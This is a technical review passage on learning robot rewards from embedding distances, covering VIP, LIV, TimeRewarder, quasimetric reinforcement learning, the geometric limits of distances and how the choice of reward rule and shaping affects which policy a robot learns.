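Better visual features don't explain the gap between VIP and R3M either. In a separate test, policies learned to imitate demonstrations using each encoder's output only as input, not as a reward. R3M averaged 55.9% success and VIP 53.6%. Two encoders can be about equally useful as policy inputs but very different as rewards.

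VIP's distances fall more smoothly than those of the other encoders. On videos of the real robot performing its tasks, the distance to the last frame should fall at every step. With VIP it rose on 24% of steps, compared with 32% for R3M, 37% for the image classifier and 44% for CLIP. The theory predicts a steady fall only if the distance equals the true value function and the robot takes a shortest path. A planner that looks 12 actions ahead can get past a brief rise but can get stuck on a long one.

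Ma and colleagues also compared VIP's reward with the simulator's hand-written reward, which uses the true positions of the arm and the objects. On 8 of the 12 tasks, the two were highly correlated from at least one camera, with R² as high as 0.95. Using the best of three cameras overstates the agreement, and the comparison covers only states that the planner visited. Even in those states, VIP's reward had local optima that did not match the hand-written reward, although R3M's were more severe.

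### Online learning and a real robot

Online reinforcement learning reached 40% success overall when VIP supplied both the reward and the policy's input. A sparse reward solved none of these tasks, even with VIP as the policy's input, so the gain came from the dense reward, not the visual features.

The 40% is a cumulative maximum: the researchers tested the policy every 10,000 steps and kept the highest success rate so far. The score would not have fallen if a policy had learned the task and later started exploiting the reward. The result therefore shows that policies can learn these tasks with the distance as a reward, but not that further optimisation won't lead them to exploit it.

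The real-robot experiments reweighted recorded data, as in the drawer example. The other tasks were pushing a transparent bottle to a line, placing a toy watermelon on a plate and folding a towel, each with 20 successful demonstrations. The table shows the number of successes out of ten trials.

| Task | VIP, weighted by reward | VIP, imitation | R3M, weighted by reward | R3M, imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
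| Close drawer | 10 | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| Push bottle | 9 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Place melon | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fold towel | 9 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the reward raised VIP's total from 13 to 34 successes out of 40. An improvement this large in all four tasks is unlikely to be due to chance. In the melon and towel tasks, every demonstration was successful, so the reward must have helped by picking out the more useful moments within demonstrations, such as gripping the edge of the towel, rather than by filtering out failures. Ma and colleagues also saw the weighted policy try again after it missed the towel or left the drawer partly open.

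They repeated the experiment with a VIP encoder trained only on the robot's own recordings for each task. The robot never succeeded with this encoder, and the arm's safety system stopped almost every attempt. Twenty or thirty recordings were far too few to train the encoder from scratch, so the VIP loss was not enough without large-scale human video.

### The reversed signs and the missing lower bound

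*TimeRewarder* derives its own reward from predicting the time between frames. In that paper, Liu and colleagues note that VIP's printed loss differs from the loss in its code, and they prove that the code's loss has no minimum.

They consider a single video with frames o₀, o₁, …, o_N, where the last is the goal. Let the distance from frame t to the goal be

dₜ = c(1 − γᴺ⁻ᵗ)/(1 − γ)

for some positive c. The left-hand term of the loss is then (1 − γ)d₀ = c(1 − γᴺ). In the right-hand term, γdₜ₊₁ − dₜ equals −c at every step, so the logarithm of the average comes to 1 − c. Adding the two gives

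L = c(1 − γᴺ) + 1 − c = 1 − cγᴺ

An encoder can lower this without limit by making c larger, because stretching all the distances raises the left-hand term by slightly less than it lowers the right-hand one.

The printed loss has the opposite problem. With its signs, the exponent is 1 + dₜ − γdₜ₊₁. The logarithm of an average of exponentials is never smaller than the average of the exponents (Jensen's inequality), so on the same video

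L ≥ 1 + (1 − γ)d₀ + [d₀ + (1 − γ)(d₁ + … + d_N₋₁)]/N

Distances are never negative, so the printed loss can't fall below 1. An encoder that gives every frame the same embedding reaches 1, because all its distances are zero. Any encoder that separates even one frame from the goal has a higher loss. Minimizing the printed loss on this video would therefore train the encoder to ignore its input.

For a video with N = 50 and γ = 0.98, the two versions give:

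| c | Distances to the goal | Code's loss | Printed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All zero | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | The discounted number of steps | 0.64 | 2.64 |
| 10 | Ten times that | −2.64 | 17.36 |
| 100 | A hundred times that | −35.42 | 164.58 |

The signs in the code match Ma and colleagues' derivation. To train the encoder, they flip the sign of the dual problem, which gives −log E[exp(x)], where x is the temporal-difference error. They then replace this with the upper bound log E[exp(−x)]. With V = −d and r = −1, −x is 1 + γd(o′, g) − d(o, g), as in the code. So the printed formula seems to contain a slip made in the final substitution, and the experiments don't depend on it.

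The missing lower bound is harder to dismiss. The derivation assumes at this stage that V is already the optimal value function, and replacing V with a distance doesn't make it optimal. In the dual problem, a separate minimisation over V would make V optimal, but VIP has no separate V left to minimise over.

How much this matters depends on whether the distances keep their shape. A larger c multiplies every reward by the same number, so the order of the frames and of a planner's candidates stays the same. In reward-weighted regression, it has the same effect as raising τ, which a researcher has to tune anyway. Liu and colleagues report that when VIP learns a useful embedding, the distances roughly match the value function times a constant, as in the table. They add that nothing guarantees this outcome, and they found the loss hard to optimise reliably. VIP's training also includes weight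 penalties and frames from other videos, which their proof leaves out and which may limit the stretching or change its form.

Ma and colleagues found that the squared temporal-difference loss gave a worse reward from the harder starting position, even though this loss can't go below zero and fixes c at 1.

Liu and colleagues also saw an error that stretching alone would not cause. They trained VIP on 100 simulated demonstrations of opening a window, then scored a failed attempt in which the arm made the opening motion in mid-air without touching the handle. VIP falsely rated the attempt as progress because it looked similar to a successful one. They attribute this kind of failure partly to the goal image, since the embedding becomes less informative for images far from the goal.

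### LIV: the same loss with language

VIP needs a picture of the finished task. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *LIV*, added a text encoder ψ so that a sentence could take the picture's place. LIV starts from CLIP's weights and trains on 90,000 captioned video segments of people working in kitchens. Its loss is VIP's loss for image goals plus a term of the kind used to train CLIP:

−log [ exp(cos(φ(g), ψ(l))) / E[exp(cos(φ(g′), ψ(l)))] ]

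Here l is the caption, g is the last frame of its clip, and g′ stands for the last frames in the training batch. As in CLIP's training, the term matches the last frame to its caption. VIP's part of the loss arranges the earlier frames around that last frame, so the distance to the caption should also fall as the clip progresses.

The two parts of LIV's loss are closely related. When the goal is a sentence and the video is one frame repeated, VIP's loss equals the CLIP term plus 1. LIV therefore gives both parts equal weight, which worked without tuning.

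LIV also replaces the negative straight-line distance with the cosine similarity divided by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.98, the result stays between −50 and 50. Because it is bounded, the proof against VIP's loss doesn't carry over directly.

On some videos of robots that were not in LIV's training data, the distance to both kinds of goal fell as the task advanced. In one of these videos, of a robot putting a hat on a bottle, the distance rose for a while in the middle. This was arguably correct, because the robot had lifted the hat higher than it needed to.

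Planning was a harder test. The table shows success rates when the goal was a sentence, before and after further training (fine-tuning) on data from the same simulator.

| Encoder | Simulated kitchen | Meta-World |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0% | 18.2% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned with the CLIP loss | 3.2% | 30.7% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned with the LIV loss | 15.2% | 45.3% |
| LIV | 1.3% | 29.7% |
| LIV, fine-tuned with the LIV loss | 20.0% | 55.2% |

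Without fine-tuning, LIV was almost useless in the simulated kitchen, regardless of how its curves looked on real videos. The two fine-tuned CLIP models provide the most informative comparison because they differ only in the loss. Fine-tuning with the CLIP loss, which uses only the last frame of each video, gave the finished scene and the sentence almost identical embeddings, but the scores of the earlier frames were erratic. A planner needs those intermediate scores most because it spends most of its time in unfinished scenes.

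### Six objectives on one backbone

VIP, R3M and LIV differ in training data or network design, so a better score for one of them may not mean that its loss is better. VIP's comparison with R3M was fairly well controlled, with the same videos and architecture, but R3M also used captions. In *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models*, Roy, Barbeau and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same model, SigLIP2, with six objectives on the same data. They used 132 expert rollouts from Meta-World, three per task, and held out pressing a button, opening a drawer and opening a door for testing.

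Their simplest objective was a triplet loss with a sentence as the anchor:

max(0, S(l, earlier frame) − S(l, later frame) + 0.3)

S is the similarity between the embeddings of the sentence and the frame. The margin is 0.3, and the loss does not depend on how many steps separate the two frames.

Roy and colleagues used two tests. In the pairwise test, they took two moments from random or flawed rollouts and checked whether the model gave the higher score to the one with the higher true reward. Guessing would be right half the time. The other test was value-order correlation (VOC), the rank correlation between a model's scores for the frames of a video and the order of those frames. It is 1 if the scores rise at every frame, about 0 if they are unrelated to time, and −1 if they fall at every frame. For example, four frames scored 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.9 have a VOC of 0.8 by Spearman's formula.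 Only the order of the scores counts, so a video in which the score barely rises until a final jump can still have a VOC of 1.

| Objective | Correct pairs, average | VOC on expert rollouts, average |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 46.9% | −0.18 |
| Triplet | 68.9% | 0.63 |
| R3M | 66.4% | 0.61 |
| Time contrast with language | 65.9% | 0.60 |
| VIP with language | 58.1% | 0.32 |
| VIP with language and images | 56.1% | 0.29 |
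| LIV | 52.1% | 0.34 |

The three objectives that rank frames directly performed similarly to one another and much better than the three based on VIP. LIV, the most elaborate, was barely better than guessing on pairs. Its training was also unstable, so Roy and colleagues had to train it at a tenth of the learning rate they used for the others.

Roy and colleagues' results are good evidence that VIP's loss has no general advantage, especially with little data. They don't overturn the original results, because the settings differ. Every score in Roy and colleagues' tests measures similarity to a sentence, while VIP uses a goal image. The original VIP was trained on millions of frames of human activity, compared with 132 rollouts in these tests. The tests also use adapted versions of R3M and LIV. R3M's language part normally sees the first frame as well, and the original LIV applies VIP's loss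 only to image goals, while the adapted version applies it to sentences too.

Every objective failed on opening a door. Averaged over three cameras, the VOC of the fine-tuned models ranged from −0.31 to 0.14, and the untrained model scored 0.12, close to the best of them. Yet the triplet and R3M objectives both ordered 65% of the door pairs correctly. A model may distinguish an arm near the handle from one far away, which is enough to order many random pairs, but still not track the door as it swings open.

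Roy and colleagues did not train a policy on any of these rewards. Their flawed rollouts are a harder test than expert videos alone, but the collection is fixed, so no model was tested on behaviour that a policy had learned by maximising that model's reward. Alakuijala and colleagues had already found that better scores on recorded human videos did not mean a better reward for pushing. The ranking in the table could therefore change once a robot is trained to maximise the scores.

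## What a straight-line distance cannot express

More data or a better loss can bring an encoder's distances closer to a value function, but the formula ‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖ limits how close they can get. The ideal distance d*(s, g) is the fewest time steps in which any policy could get from state s to goal g. A robot that lowered d* by one at every step would reach the goal as fast as possible, so −d* would be a near-perfect reward. In many environments, however, no encoder can produce straight-line distances that equal d* for every pair of states.

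### Metrics and midpoints

A metric is a function d with four properties:

- d(x, y) is never negative.
- d(x, y) is zero exactly when x and y are the same.
- d(x, y) = d(y, x), which is symmetry.
- d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), which is the triangle inequality.

Straight-line distance has all four properties. The minimum number of steps from x to z also always obeys the triangle inequality, because going through y is one possible route and the shortest route can't be longer than that. But unlike many metrics, straight-line distance gives any two points exactly one midpoint.

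Suppose three rooms, A, B and C, open onto a junction J. Each room is one step from the junction and two steps from each other room, and every move works equally well in both directions. The textbook chapter *Embedding Finite Metric Spaces into Normed Spaces* gives this star as an example of four points that fit into no Euclidean space. The proof is short:

1. Suppose the straight-line distances between the embeddings are all correct. Then φ(J) is 1 away from φ(A) and from φ(B), which are 2 apart.
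2. A point off the segment between φ(A) and φ(B) would make the trip longer than 2. So φ(J) lies on the segment, halfway along: φ(J) = (φ(A) + φ(B))/2.
3. For the same reason, φ(J) = (φ(A) + φ(C))/2.
4. Therefore φ(B) = φ(C), although B and C should be 2 apart.

The proof holds in any number of dimensions, so an embedding of 1,024 numbers fails just as one of two numbers does. Discounting doesn't help much either. With VIP's γ of 0.98, two steps count as a distance of 1.98, but three points that are each 1 away from a centre can't all be more than √3 (about 1.73) from one another.

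The best compromise puts the rooms at the corners of an equilateral triangle with the junction in the middle. The rooms are then 1.73 apart instead of 2. This error would hardly matter for a reward, since the junction is still nearer to each room than the other rooms are. The harm grows with the number of branches. Suppose many corridors, each ten steps long, leave the junction at right angles to one another in the embedding space. When a robot takes the last step out of a wrong corridor, its true distance to the goal room falls from 11 to 10, but the embedding distance falls only from 10.05 to 10, which removes most of the reward for backing out of a dead end.

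Distortion is much worse for some networks of states. *The Geometry of Graphs and Some of Its Algorithmic Applications* proves that for expanders, which are sparse but very well connected, the unavoidable distortion grows with the logarithm of the number of states, however many dimensions the Euclidean space has. An arm moving over a table is unlikely to produce such a network, so this result is a worst case for robots.

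Changing the distance formula is enough to represent the star itself. If the junction is at (0, 0) and the rooms are at (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1), adding up the absolute differences between coordinates, instead of taking the straight-line distance, gives all six distances correctly in only two dimensions.

### Spilling is quick, unspilling is impossible

A robot can spill a cup of water in a second, but no sequence of arm movements will put the water back. The minimum number of steps from full to spilled may be 10, while the number from spilled to full is infinite. Every symmetric distance is the same in both directions, so replacing straight-line distance with a sum of absolute differences doesn't help.

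In a video of someone spilling water, the spilled cup appears a moment after the full one, so an encoder trained on elapsed time places the two images close together. If the goal image shows the full cup, a robot that has just ruined the task by spilling the water is rewarded as if it were almost at the goal.

Florensa and colleagues acknowledged this limit for their own embedding, which they trained to make distances match the number of steps. They expected the assumption that actions can be reversed to hold for slow manipulation, where an arm can push an object back to where it was, but not necessarily for deformable objects or tasks such as throwing.

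The star and the spill cause problems only when one encoder has to handle many goals, as VIP's does, because any later frame in a clip can be the goal during its training. An encoder with a single goal can place every image on a number line at its number of remaining steps, with the goal at 0 and the spilled cup far away. The distances between other pairs of images will be wrong, but the reward doesn't depend on them.

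### Quasimetric networks

A quasimetric keeps the triangle inequality but drops symmetry. To see how a network can compute one, let x be the amount of water in the cup, between 0 and 1, and define

d(x, y) = max(0, x − y) + 1000 · max(0, y − x)

Straight-line distance is the same in both directions, so it cannot express a distance of 1 from a full cup to an empty one and 1,000 from an empty cup to a full one. In *An Inductive Bias for Distances*, Pitis, Chan and colleagues (2020) built networks that learn a distance formula together with the encoder. The formula can give a different distance in each direction, and it satisfies the triangle inequality by construction. They tested the networks on the four corners of a square, with distance measured along the sides. To match these distances with straight lines, two different corners would both have to sit at the midpoint between the other two.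 The learned formulas fitted the distances in two dimensions, while straight-line distance left an error in any number of dimensions.

Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023) proved in *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* that if a robot receives a penalty for every step until it reaches its goal, the lowest possible total penalty, as a function of start and goal, is always a quasimetric. They also proved that every quasimetric is the lowest total penalty in some environment. For a single fixed goal, the lowest total penalty can be any function of the state.

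Their training method, quasimetric reinforcement learning (QRL), uses a network design by Wang and Isola that can approximate any quasimetric. With a cost of 1 per step, it solves

maximise the average of d(s, g) over random pairs of states
subject to d(s, s′) ≤ 1 for every recorded step from s to s′

Wang and colleagues compare this to pulling apart two objects joined by several chains that can't stretch. The objects separate until the shortest chain is taut, so the distance between them equals that chain's length. In QRL, the limit on each recorded step fixes the length of the links, and the triangle inequality keeps any two states from being further apart than the shortest recorded route between them. Maximising the average distance removes the slack. VIP's loss has nothing that fixes the length of a single step.

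The method was tested on MountainCar, a simulated task in which a car has to climb a hill and gravity makes the way up very different from the way down. All methods learned from the same recordings of random driving. Scores are normalised so that perfect planning gets 100, and each row shows a network trained for many goals.

| Method | Top of the hill | Nine different goals |
|---|---|---|
| QRL | 95.9 | 85.6 |
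| QRL's objective with straight-line distance | 96.1 | 73.3 |
| Q-learning | 89.3 | 22.1 |
| Q-learning with a quasimetric network | 96.3 | 85.5 |
| Contrastive reinforcement learning | 83.9 | 53.8 |
| Contrastive, with a quasimetric network | 83.9 | 72.3 |

Using straight-line distance didn't lower the score when the goal was the top of the hill, but it lowered it by 12 points across nine goals. Most of the benefit here came from the quasimetric network rather than from QRL's objective, since ordinary Q-learning (a standard way of learning the value of each action) did just as well with the same kind of network. On simulated Fetch robot arms, however, Q-learning with a quasimetric network was among the weakest methods. Wang and colleagues explain that Q-learning estimates the values of imperfect policies before it reaches the optimal ones, and those earlier values needn't form a quasimetric.

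QRL's main weakness is that it assumes each action always has the same result. If a grasp succeeds once in ten tries, the constraint pushes the distance across that one recorded success towards 1, although the robot will need about ten attempts on average. A reward based on that distance would overrate states from which reaching the goal depends on luck. Camera images also break the assumption, because they leave out part of the state, but QRL still learned faster than the other methods on the image versions of the Fetch tasks. *Goal Reaching with Eikonal-Constrained Hierarchical Quasimetric Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the method to continuous time, where the optimal distance satisfies a differential equation that links it to the costs and the dynamics.

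A quasimetric can also help where the way there and the way back take equally long. In *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*, Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026) trained image encoders with the same value-learning loss and changed only the distance. Switching from a straight-line distance to a quasimetric raised planning success from 63% to 71% in a room with a dividing wall, and from 49% to 63% in small mazes. They attribute the gains to the quasimetric network's greater expressiveness. The star example suggests why that would matter even when movement is reversible, since walls and corridors create detours that straight-line distances can't reproduce.

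Their distances between faraway states were probably still inaccurate, because training includes few examples of any particular distant pair, and a discounted value hardly changes from one step to the next when the goal is far off. A more flexible formula can represent the correct distances, but the network still has to learn them from data.

### Estimating the chance of reaching the goal

Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the distance with a probability. Their method trains two encoders, φ for a state together with an action and ψ for a goal. A classifier has to tell whether a given state really came later in the same recording or was drawn at random from all the data, and its only input is the inner product of the two embeddings (multiply them entry by entry and add up the results). The best possible classifier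 has

φ(s, a) · ψ(g) = log [ p(g | s, a) / p(g) ]

Here p(g | s, a) is the chance that the robot is at g at a later moment, with sooner moments weighted more, and p(g) is how common g is in the data overall. If the goal makes up 1% of all recorded states but 5% of those that follow a certain action, the inner product is log 5, or about 1.6. The policy picks the action with the highest inner product, and p(g) doesn't affect the choice because it is the same for every action.

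An inner product of two different embeddings needn't be symmetric, so spilling and unspilling can get different scores. It also works for actions whose results vary, because it represents a probability. But it doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so good estimates for two halves of a route don't guarantee anything about the whole. The method also needs recorded actions, so it can't learn from ordinary videos of people.

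The larger drawback is that p(g | s, a) describes the robots that collected the data, not the best possible robot. If they usually wandered off when the drawer was nearly shut, a nearly shut drawer gets a low score. In MountainCar, where the data came from random driving, Wang and colleagues found that the learned values mostly resembled those of a random driver. When the robot practises, Eysenbach and colleagues reduce this problem by collecting new data with the improved policy and retraining, but a reward model that stays fixed after training can't be corrected this way.

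### Keeping straight lines and planning around the errors

Park, Kreiman and Levine (2024), in *Foundation Policies with Hilbert Representations*, kept the straight-line distance and accepted that it would be approximate. (A Hilbert space is a space with an inner product, and theirs is an ordinary Euclidean one.) They set V(s, g) = −‖φ(s) − φ(g)‖ and train the encoder on recorded steps by minimising

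w · (−1 + γV(s′, g) − V(s, g))²

This is the squared temporal-difference error that Ma and colleagues also tried, with an added weight w. The weight is large when the recorded step was better than V predicted and small when it was worse, so V reflects the best behaviour in the data more than the average. The loss doesn't involve the actions. *Learning The Minimum Action Distance* (2025) trained a model of this kind with 62.5% of the goals taken from later in the same recording and the rest from anywhere in the dataset, so the encoder also trained on goals that the recording never reached.

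Park and colleagues list three limits themselves: the distance is symmetric, an exact embedding may not exist even for reversible environments, and discounting changes the step counts. They therefore don't use V as the reward. Their policy learns to move through the embedding space in any direction z that it receives, with the reward

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

To reach a goal, the robot sets z to point from φ(s) to φ(g). Park and colleagues prove that this gives the fastest route if four times the largest embedding error, plus a term for imperfect movement, stays below one step. In the star, straight-line distances must be off by at least 0.098 steps for each step between a room and the junction. The guarantee cannot apply once the rooms are three steps from the junction, because the error is then at least 0.29 steps, and four times that is more than 1.

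Midpoint planning makes up for some of the error. The robot searches a sample of recorded states for one that is about equally far from itself and the goal, and as close to both as possible, then heads for that state. It can repeat the search to find a point a quarter or an eighth of the way along. Each target is closer than the goal, so the direction towards it is more reliable. Across four sets of recordings from two simulated mazes, this raised the average score from 34.6 to 58.3. On four sets of kitchen manipulation recordings, the score fell slightly on all four, from an average of 58.8 to 54.5. A straight line cuts across a maze's corridors, and this may happen less in the kitchen tasks.

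Boock, Akgül and colleagues (2026), in *Hitting Time Isomorphism for Multi-Stage Planning with Foundation Policies*, add direction to this approach. They multiply the straight-line distance by exp(β(1 − cos ξ)), where ξ is the angle between the robot's movement in the embedding space and a learned direction for the goal. They then build a graph of recorded states and search it for the shortest path. Shortest paths obey the triangle inequality whatever the weights of the individual links.

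On one set of recordings from the larger of those two mazes, the score rose from 65.2 with symmetric costs to 73.8 with directed ones. On a set of kitchen recordings, it was 60.4 with both. The experiments used β = 0.1, so the costs of two opposite movements can differ by a factor of at most e^0.2, or about 1.22. That may be enough to break ties between routes through a maze, but it is too small to represent an irreversible change, such as water spilling from a cup.

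### TimeRewarder: signed time between two frames

TimeRewarder gives up the goal image and the many goals. Liu and colleagues train a separate model for each task, on 100 videos of an expert doing it. The model takes two frames, u and v, from the same video of T frames and predicts the signed time between them as a fraction of the whole:

(v − u)/(T − 1)

In a video of 101 frames, the target is 0.2 for frames 30 and 50, and −0.2 for the same frames in reverse order. A distance cannot be negative, so the output is neither a metric nor a quasimetric. It is more like the difference between two positions on a number line, which is enough for a single task.

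An image encoder that starts from CLIP's weights embeds each frame, and one linear layer turns the pair of embeddings into a prediction. Three choices in the training matter:

- Reversed pairs serve as examples of failure. All the videos show successes, but a video of a ball leaving the gripper is useful practice for recognising a drop, and playing a grasp backwards provides one.
- Pairs of frames that are close together come up more often, in inverse proportion to the gap. The reward depends on neighbouring frames, so the model has to be accurate there.
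- The target is two-hot. The range from −1 to 1 has 20 bins, and each target spreads its weight over the nearest two. If these stand for −0.05 and 0.05, a target of 0.01 puts a weight of 0.4 on the first and 0.6 on the second. The model learns to predict the weights, as a classifier would.

When Liu and colleagues left out the reversed pairs, success dropped sharply on two tasks with many failed grasps: pushing with a stick and putting a ball in a basket. Predicting the number directly instead of using bins hurt performance most in tasks where long preparation leads to a short, decisive movement, such as lifting a ring off a peg.

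During practice, the reward for each step is the model's output for the frames before and after it, plus a bonus when the simulator reports success. The bonus is ten times the largest learned reward in the first 100 rollouts. On nine of the ten Meta-World tasks, TimeRewarder learned faster and reached a higher success rate than VIP and several other learned rewards that received the same bonus. Giving VIP its original image network instead of CLIP's didn't change the result.

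Without the bonus, policies trained on the learned reward alone completed parts of the tasks but never succeeded within the 200,000 steps. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the short training time. The results support using TimeRewarder as guidance towards a success signal, but longer tests are needed to find out whether it could replace one.

They also compared the rewards on one successful and one failed rollout from each of two tasks. In the failed basketball attempt, the arm grasped the ball but never lifted it. TimeRewarder rewarded the grasp but nothing after it, while VIP did not reward the partial progress. PROGRESSOR, which estimates where a frame lies between a start and a goal image, gave its maximum reward as soon as the gripper closed.

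In the failed window attempt, the gripper made the opening motion in mid-air. VIP and Rank2Reward, which learns only the order of frames, both wrongly scored this as progress, whereas TimeRewarder's score rose only when the gripper made contact. Rank2Reward uses no goal image, so the goal image can't fully explain this error. The researchers picked two failures as representative, and these show that TimeRewarder can detect such cases, but not how often it does.

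### When one image means two different things

A quasimetric and a signed time can express more than a straight-line distance, but both depend on the camera image. In visual aliasing, two different states produce the same image, so every encoder of single images gives them the same embedding.

Liu and colleagues describe a robot that reaches for a drawer, opens it, puts an object inside and pulls its hand back. The same image, o₁, appears four steps before the goal, when the hand is on its way in, and one step before the goal, when it is on its way out. A model that predicts the number of steps left from o₁ by minimising squared error predicts the average, 2.5.

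| Image | Steps left | Prediction from one image |
|---|---|---|
| o₀ | 5 | 5 |
| o₁, hand reaching in | 4 | 2.5 |
| o₂ | 3 | 3 |
| o₃ | 2 | 2 |
| o₁, hand pulling back | 1 | 2.5 |
| Goal | 0 | 0 |

The robot makes progress at every step, but the prediction rises twice. It rises from 2.5 to 3 when the robot moves on from the first o₁, so a reward based on the change would punish the robot for starting to open the drawer. More training data would only make the average more precise.

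Aliasing is most serious at the goal. A photograph of a closed drawer looks the same whether or not the object is inside. If the object has fallen off the table and out of view, the embedding distance to the goal image is zero even though the task has failed.

Earlier frames can separate the two cases. In the drawer example, one extra frame is enough, because o₀ comes before the first o₁ and o₃ comes before the second. Liu and colleagues list tasks with a lot of back-and-forth movement as a current limitation of TimeRewarder. They propose giving it a short history of frames for these tasks, but report no test of the idea. A fixed window of frames fails if the robot pauses for longer than the window.

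Florensa and colleagues suggested using earlier frames to address a related problem. Their simulated arm kept swinging around its goal position, and they suspected this was because a single image doesn't show speed. An arm passing through the goal at full speed looks the same as one that has stopped there.

Eysenbach and colleagues measured how much hidden information can reduce success in a simulated pushing task. When they made the camera follow the robot's hand, so that a wall hid the puck at the start, success fell from 75% with a fixed camera to about 35%. The policy had no memory, and at the start nothing in its image showed where the puck was, though the moving view may also have made the task harder in other ways.

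## Turning the distance into a reward

A learning algorithm needs a reward at every step, and there are several ways to compute one from the same embedding distance. The choice affects which behaviour earns the most reward.

### Scoring each image by its distance

In RIG, Nair and colleagues used the negative distance at every step. If o′ is the image after the action, the reward is

r = −‖φ(o′) − φ(g)‖

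They also tried a Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to the numbers in the embedding that the encoder determines more precisely, but the plain distance worked better. Because the reward is computed from only two embeddings, they could replace a recorded step's goal with a randomly drawn goal embedding and recompute the reward, so that one step could train the policy for many goals.

Sermanet and colleagues compared each frame of the robot's attempt with the frame at the same time in a demonstration. If x is the distance between the two embeddings, the reward is

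r = −αx² − β√(c + x²)

where α and β are weights and c is a small constant. The squared term matters most when x is large, and the root when x is small. With both weights at 1 and c near zero, reducing x from 10 to 9 gains 19 from the squared term and 1 from the root. Reducing it from 0.2 to 0.1 gains only 0.03 from the squared term but 0.1 from the root, so the robot still has a reason to be precise.

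Zakka and colleagues dropped the frame-by-frame comparison and used

r = −‖φ(o′) − ḡ‖² / κ

where ḡ is the average embedding of the demonstrations' last frames. The scale κ is the average distance from a demonstration's first frame to ḡ, which keeps the rewards in a range that suits the learning algorithm.

A distance predicted by a network may not be zero even when both images are the same. In the human videos that Alakuijala and colleagues used, people often stayed still after finishing, so a regression model can learn that some time separates two identical finished scenes. They therefore subtracted this residual:

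r = −max(0, d(o′, g) − d(g, g)) / T

They set T so that a typical starting distance came to about 1/3, to keep the learned reward from overriding the reward of 1 for success.

A threshold turns the distance into a sparse reward, which is 1 if d(o′, g) < ε and 0 otherwise. If ε is too large, failures count as successes, and if it is too small, the robot may never receive the reward, because two photographs of a finished task rarely match exactly.

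### Rewarding the change in distance

Ma and colleagues reward the reduction in distance over a step. With S(o) = −d(o, g), their rule is

r = S(o′) − S(o) = d(o, g) − d(o′, g)

Suppose one rollout has distances of 10, 7 and 4, and another has 10, 12 and 4. The table gives each rollout's undiscounted total reward under each rule, with κ = 10, d(g, g) = 1, T = 30 and ε = 5.

| Reward per step | 10, 7, 4 | 10, 12, 4 |
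|---|---|---|
| Negative distance | −11 | −16 |
| Negative squared distance, divided by κ | −6.5 | −16 |
| Negative distance less the residual, divided by T | −0.3 | −0.47 |
| Threshold | 1 | 1 |
| Change in distance | 6 | 6 |
| Change in distance, gains only | 6 | 8 |

Under the change rule, the intermediate distances cancel, so the total reward depends only on the first and last. This helps when a robot has to back away from an object before gripping it again. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* that a distance between embeddings can make such a retreat look like lost progress. The change rule gives the robot a negative reward for the retreat but makes up for it with a positive reward when the robot returns.

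Discounting makes the reward for regaining lost progress slightly smaller than the penalty for losing it. *World Potential Model* (2026) compares a steady rollout, with progress values of 1, 1, 1, to one with values of 1, 0, 1, and shows that the steady rollout scores higher by ρ(1 − ρ), where ρ is the discount factor. When ρ is 0.98, the difference is only about 0.02.

The change rule is more sensitive to noise. If the distance falls from 10 to 0 over 50 steps, the average reward is 0.2 per step. If each distance estimate has an independent error of about 1, the difference between two consecutive estimates has an error of about 1.4, or seven times the average reward. Alakuijala and colleagues tried both forms and found that the negative distance worked better, possibly for this reason.

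Ignoring increases in distance, as in the last row of the table, is a mistake because the robot can then earn reward by repeatedly moving away and coming back. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested a bonus that ignored increases in small grid mazes, using distances between positions instead of embeddings. They calculated that stepping back and forth between two cells could earn about as much as reaching the goal. The agent did not learn the task in any of their 20 training runs with this bonus.

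### Why shaping cannot correct a wrong distance

Adding and subtracting γS(o′) splits the change rule into two parts:

S(o′) − S(o) = (1 − γ)S(o′) + [γS(o′) − S(o)]

The part in brackets is potential-based shaping, with S as the potential. Its discounted sum over T steps is

Σ γᵗ[γS(oₜ₊₁) − S(oₜ)] = γᵀS(o_T) − S(o₀)

because every intermediate distance appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Over a long rollout γᵀ approaches zero, leaving −S(o₀), which no policy can change. The policies therefore keep the order that the other part, (1 − γ)S(o′), gives them. That part is the negative distance multiplied by a constant.

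So the change rule has the same best policy as the raw distance. Ma and colleagues present this as an advantage, since shaping can speed up learning without changing the best policy. But that policy may be wrong. If an image of an open drawer has the embedding closest to the goal's, the best policy is to hold the drawer open, and shaping only helps the robot find this policy sooner.

Shaping is safer when a separate, correct reward defines the task. *Event2Reward* (2026), for example, adds β(γp′ − p) to the environment's own reward, where p and p′ are a model's estimates of progress before and after the step. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* notes that the best policy stays the same even if the potential is wrong or changes during training. A bad distance can therefore slow training, but it cannot make a failing policy the best one.

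When episodes can end early, this guarantee holds only if the potential is zero in every state that ends an episode, including failures. If the potential is the negative distance, a robot that knocks the object off the table at a distance of 5, ending the episode, receives +5 in that step. Earlier shaping rewards offset this over the whole episode, but a policy in training may respond to the large immediate reward first. In one of Khabibullaev and Dandekar's mazes, stepping into lava ends the episode. Halfway to the goal, an agent received about +0.5 from straight-line shaping for stepping into lava, but only about +0.12 for the best step towards the goal. Straight-line shaping more than doubled the number of deaths early in training.

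How much shaping helps depends on the potential. In the same maze, shaping with the shortest-path distance sped up learning, while shaping with the straight-line distance made no detectable difference compared with the sparse reward alone. Both potentials leave the best policy almost unchanged.

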